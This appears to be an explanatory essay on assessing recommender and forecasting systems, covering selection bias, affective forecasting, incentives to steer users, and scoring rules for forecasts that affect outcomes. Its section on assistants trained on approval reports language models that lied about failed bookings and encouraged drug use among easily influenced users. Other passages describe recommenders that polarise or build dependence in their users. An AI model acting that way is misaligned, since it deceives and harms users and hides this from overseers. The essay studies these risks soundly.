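Only 2.1 percent of the expectations led to a rating that the researchers could use. Users went on to rate 10.2 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. People rarely watch films they expect to hate, so they don't often find out when they were wrong about one.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones, so that the results would represent 16,490 expectations about reasonably well-known films. After weighting, the correlation was 0.75 for users, 0.53 and 0.54 for the two main trained recommenders, and 0.44 for MovieLens. The correction is valid only if, among films alike in everything the researchers measured, whether a user enters a rating doesn't depend on what the rating would be. That would be false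 if, for example, users who switch off a disappointing film after 20 minutes never rate it. Their mistaken expectations would be missing from the data, and users would look like better forecasters than they are.

An assessor who can run a new test could avoid the problem by choosing the items and paying people to try them, much as the anchoring experiments had everyone watch the same episode. People would then also report on things they expected to dislike. But the test would measure only enjoyment, because the participants would no longer choose.

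### Evidence that people predict their own enjoyment badly

Many psychologists would have expected the recommenders to predict more accurately. *Do you know what makes you happy?* (Harvard Gazette, 2009) describes an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, and others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed dating him. The second group predicted much more accurately, yet both groups thought the profile and photograph would be more useful. A second experiment, in which people predicted how they would feel about criticism from a peer, had a similar result.

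A recommender that predicts from other people's ratings works on the same principle, so these experiments seem to favour it over the person. But the experiments were small. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports 25 people in the dating experiment and 88 in the other. The women also had very little information to predict from. A film enthusiast may know the cast, the plot and the reviews, and so already has some idea of what other people thought. In the MovieLens data, the closest equivalent to a stranger's verdict is a film's average rating, which had a correlation of only 0.25 with the user's own rating.

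Other research finds that people tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect them. Some of this may come from how the questions are worded. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues argue that people can accurately predict their feelings about an event, and that studies find exaggeration because they ask about feelings in general. Film ratings should avoid this problem because they are about the film. On average, MovieLens users' expectations were within 0.02 stars of their later ratings.

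Forecasts can also be accurate on average but poor at predicting how one day will differ from another. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on a scale from 0 to 100. They overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 or 3 points. But when they predicted a day 10 points better than usual for them, it turned out only about 3 points better. They knew their usual mood much better than how it would change from day to day. Films should be easier to forecast, because a film is already finished, while tomorrow's mood depends on events nobody can foresee. Even so, the pattern resembles the MovieLens result, where users' small advantage over the stacked model came mainly from knowing their own average.

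Algorithms have also beaten friends and relatives at predicting which jokes a person will find funny. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Making sense of recommendations*. In one of their studies, described by Sunstein in Valley News (2016), museum visitors in 61 pairs, mostly friends or family, each rated 12 jokes. Each visitor then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm that used the same four ratings, along with data from 454 people, predicted better. In another comparison with 75 pairs, the algorithm was right 61 percent of the time and people 57 percent, according to *It's No Joke*.

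The museum visitors rated the jokes before the algorithm predicted their ratings, so the predictions couldn't have influenced them. The algorithm's success is therefore good evidence that a recommender can learn people's tastes. But it outperformed people who were predicting someone else's taste, such as a husband guessing what his wife would like. This doesn't show that a system knows what she likes better than she does. To test that claim, an assessor has to compare the system's predictions with her own.

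## Check whether the system is rewarded for making people predictable

A private test measures how well a system forecasts people as they are at the time. If training also rewards the system for changing people, more and more of its later accuracy may come from those changes. An assessor can often find out what the training rewards just by asking the company, even if nobody has measured the system's influence.

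A model can influence people as a side effect, without being rewarded for it. In the earlier film example, retraining doubled the forecast because each model fitted the latest log, and nothing rewarded the service for raising it. Training rewards influence when a model scores better because it changed people. Rewarded influence pushes people in whatever direction improves the score, whereas a side effect can push them in any direction. Better training methods will probably make rewarded influence stronger.

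### When steering pays

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by making its users more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) takes up this concern for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Such a system might choose recommendations for their long-term effect on the user as well as for their fit with the user's current interests.

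The argument holds only if the system's outputs change what people do later, the reward counts that later behaviour, and the training method can find strategies that exploit this.

Suppose a service recommends one mix to Ana on each of two evenings, and its reward is the number of plays. She has a 60 percent chance of playing a folk mix and a 40 percent chance of playing an electronic one. But if the service recommends an electronic mix on the first evening, her taste shifts, and her chance of playing an electronic mix on the second evening rises to 90 percent.

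| Recommended on both evenings | Expected plays, first evening | Expected plays, second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Electronic | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that counts only the first evening recommends folk, while one that counts both evenings recommends electronic music and changes her taste. On the second evening, that system's forecast that she will play the mix is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it had left her taste alone.

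The incentive to steer disappears if any condition fails. If the first recommendation didn't affect Ana's taste, starting with electronic music would bring at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 plays. If the reward counts the second evening at less than two-thirds of the first, folk again gives the higher reward. And if the service has only recommended folk to people like her, its log has no record of what happens after an electronic mix.

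People who click more aren't always more predictable. Someone who plays half of what the service recommends is harder to forecast than someone who plays 5 percent. A reward for plays would favour users like the first person, while a reward for accuracy would favour users like the second. In Ana's case, both rewards favour steering. Steering her doesn't reduce the accuracy reward, because a 60 percent chance is exactly as hard to forecast as a 40 percent one. Russell's claim therefore applies best where predictable people also click more, and an assessor should ask whether the company rewards plays or accuracy.

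### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their accuracy by steering, or changing the data they have to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive to steer is present if steering would improve the system's score. A present incentive is revealed if the system would learn to steer given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it wouldn't. A company's system that doesn't currently steer may therefore have a hidden incentive that a new training method would reveal.

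In the simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can make the next round easier by adding at least 0.25 to its squared error in this one.

Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't give up current accuracy to make later numbers predictable. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often did give up current accuracy in this way. Each program still trained only on its current error, but selection between programs favoured those that had made their own task easier.

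A company does something similar if it tries several ranking models for a month each and keeps the one that gets the most engagement. Each model may have trained only on the next click, but choosing between them this way rewards effects that build up over the month. An assessor should therefore ask how engineers choose between models as well as how they train each one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Population-based training shifted users more only when the recommender was over 60 percent accurate. With less accurate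 recommenders, it shifted them less.

The users were simulated, and the researchers built both kinds of change into them, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real people respond. It does show that the training method can affect how much a system steers users.

It also shows that a system can become more accurate without changing anyone's taste, by driving away people who are hard to predict. Suppose a service correctly predicts 90 percent of the choices of 60 users and 50 percent of the choices of another 40. Its overall accuracy is 74 percent. If half of the second group leave, overall accuracy rises to 80 percent, although accuracy within each group is unchanged. An assessor can detect this by asking for accuracy and departure rates for each type of user.

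### Steering in simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They identify it by comparing the strategy the system learned with the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Any difference counts as tampering. Nobody can run this comparison on real people, but a company with a simulator can turn off the effect on preferences and retrain the system.

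Their own simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, an assumption loosely based on research into social media.

The recommender learned to work in three phases. With a left-wing user, it first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user's tastes. Then it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. For the second half of the session, it showed mostly left-wing articles, by which time the user had become keener on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users and followed the existing tastes of centrists. It used the same strategy with users who weren't in the training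 data.

However, tampering brought little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random, and then only articles from the source with the most clicks, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on tampering when such an alternative existed. But the comparison is imperfect, because the random recommendations included some opposing articles, which also polarised users a little.

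Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want companies to estimate such effects before release. An induced preference shift is a lasting change in what a person likes that the system's outputs caused. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it estimates each user's preferences and how they change.
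2. Let the new recommender interact with simulated users based on this model.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.

They use two standards of safety. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, and the other is the change that random recommendations would produce, which they call the natural preference shift. They ask how much a person with those safe preferences would have valued the items the user chose under the new recommender. The penalty lowers the reward when those items score badly by the safe standards. In the results below, higher scores are better.

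| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced 31 percent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but users ended up choosing things they would originally have seen almost no value in. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent.

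All these users were simulated too. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, made users choose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. They also picked a setting where a long-horizon system would act on that incentive. The results show that Russell's mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

The figures in the table also come from training and evaluation with the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. When the researchers trained and evaluated long-horizon recommenders with their estimated model instead, the penalised one still scored higher. But the unpenalised one's estimated total score across the three measures was 7.17, compared with a true total of 3.36. A company that relied on the estimate would have picked the better system but underestimated how much the other one steered users.

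The experiments on real platforms described earlier are relevant mainly to the first condition, that outputs change people. The second condition is also realistic, since Facebook has built reinforcement learning into its systems and YouTube has explored rewards over longer periods. To test the whole argument on real users, a company could repeat the earlier year-long experiment on new subscribers with two recommenders that differ only in how far into the future their rewards extend.

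### AI assistants trained on approval

An AI assistant can influence its own ratings in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

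In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 percent of them would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while responding appropriately to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and for flattering users were no worse than before training. An average approval rate would also hide this behaviour, so an assessor needs separate results for the people who are easiest to influence.

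The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. Another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, which stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

Language models played the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the real people judging their answers. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to simulated users, although the stakes in that study were lower.

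These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, mathematically models an adviser whose reward covers a long relationship. The model tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, which plays the same role as s in the earlier accuracy formula. Oberman assumes that people who rely more on an adviser also rate the same answer more highly.

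In Oberman's example, a message that builds dependence costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval now. It raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before. The message therefore gains

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

over a session of n rounds. For 15 rounds the gain is about 0.097 points, less than the cost, and for 16 rounds it is about 0.102. So the best strategy is to answer plainly in 15-round sessions and to build dependence in 16-round ones, although the reward for each message is the same.

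The exact threshold means little outside the example, but how long people have used an assistant matters for any claim about its accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right about 60 percent of uninfluenced choices. If the share of people who follow its predictions grows from 25 to 50 percent with longer use, its observed accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent even though it has learned nothing new. An assessor should therefore test an assistant with as much memory and as long a period of use as it has with real users.

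### Whether a short horizon solves the problem

One proposed remedy is to reward the system only for the immediate response. In the two-evening example, this stops the service from changing Ana's taste. A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on changing preferences gives two general reasons why it can help. Some kinds of influence take several steps, so a system that looks only one step ahead can't learn them. Others reduce the reward at first and increase it later. Showing conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first, loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in each later round, so it produces a net gain only over three rounds or more.

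They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will always gain by changing a person if the changed person can yield a higher average reward than an unchanged one.

But a system with a short horizon can ignore future harms as well as future gains. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less over time. A system that counts only immediate clicks will keep showing it, while one that also counts later effects can learn to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

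A short-horizon system can also change people without being rewarded for it. If Ana had a 65 percent chance of playing the electronic mix on the first evening, the system that counts only that evening would recommend it, and her taste would still shift. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the same tastes as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

It is also hard to make sure that a system has a short horizon. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating lost a player half a point in the current round and gained a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate. They set a program using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to give later rounds no weight, but it still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its last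 action, so it credited cooperation with points that came from cooperating in the previous round.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix such problems by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that another program would benefit from any steering. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender. Oberman considers a similar remedy for assistants: wiping the memory and restoring the person's original level of reliance before the assistant can be rewarded for building dependence. That removes the incentive but doesn't undo earlier steering, and users lose the benefits of an assistant that remembers them.

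A short horizon is therefore good evidence that training doesn't reward long-term steering, as long as engineers also choose between models based on short-term results. An assessor still has to measure whether people's tastes have changed, because a short horizon doesn't rule that out.

### Choosing a baseline for a penalty

Penalising shifts in people's preferences directly requires someone to decide which shifts to penalise. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline treats every change as suspect. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently. A system that relies on an old model of the user's tastes would keep recommending few political articles.

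Serving people's initial preferences can even require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then hate it. The assistant should still keep him writing if it goes by his original preferences.

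The natural preference shift allows for change, but random recommendations aren't neutral either. In the 2022 simulation, they shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A company that adopts this baseline treats the effect of random lists as the right amount of change. The baseline would also penalise a recommender that helped people discover something they were glad to find, if random lists would rarely have shown it.

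Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter rule, under which a system may influence people only if every version of them would find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing, because he and the conspiracy theorist he might become disagree. How users themselves want to change would be a more natural baseline, but the company would have to ask them. Whatever baseline the company picks, an assessor should ask for results under at least one other.

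### Why rewarding honest forecasts can fail

A company could instead reward the system for honest forecasts. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting its true belief. Squared error is proper when forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts do affect outcomes, reporting a true belief generally doesn't earn the best expected grade, even under these rules.

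Let R(p) be the share of people who play an album after a public forecast of p. Putting R(p) in place of the true chance q in the earlier formula for expected squared error gives

E(p) = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

An honest forecast matches its own result, so p = R(p). For this forecast to have the lowest error, a small change in p must not reduce E. The slope of E is

E′(p) = 2(p − R(p))(1 − R′(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2R(p))

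where R′(p) measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. At an honest forecast the first term is zero, which leaves

E′(p) = R′(p)(1 − 2p)

This is zero only if people don't respond to a small change in the forecast or if the forecast is exactly 50 percent. Otherwise, the forecaster can reduce its error by being slightly dishonest.

An exaggerated forecast can have a lower expected error even when it influences people much less than in the earlier example, where the forecast counted for half of the new chance. Suppose that R(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, so each 10 points added to the forecast raise the share who play the album by only 2 points. The honest forecast is 80 percent, with an expected error of 0.16. A forecast of 90 percent is 8 points too high, but its expected error is about 0.154.

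Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule rewards a dishonest forecast for some pattern of responses, even when people respond weakly and only one honest forecast exists. For two outcomes, such as playing an album or not, they can design rules that keep the dishonesty as small as they like. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly where the reward for accuracy is small. For three or more outcomes, such as which of ten albums someone will play, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

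An alternative is to choose each forecast as though the outcomes were fixed, as ordinary retraining does. If the forecasts stop changing, the result is performatively stable and therefore honest in this sense. It can still be far from what people would have chosen without a forecast, as in the earlier film example.

When several forecasts would each be accurate once published, the scoring rule also affects which one the system is rewarded most for giving. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system publishes the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate. Under squared error, 10 and 90 percent score equally well and 60 percent scores worse, so the system gets no more reward for the forecast that probably saves the bank than for the one that probably ruins it. Retraining removes the reward for choosing an extreme forecast, but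 the forecast it settles on depends on the starting point.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having forecasters compete to predict what would follow from each possible action. If the rule grades each forecaster relative to the others, a forecaster that steers toward a more predictable outcome also helps its rivals, so it gains less from steering. The paper also cites an earlier result that a single forecaster can have an incentive to be honest about every action if the decision-maker sometimes takes each one at random. To apply this, a recommender would sometimes show each item at random, whatever its forecast, and collect enough data on the displays it rarely uses.
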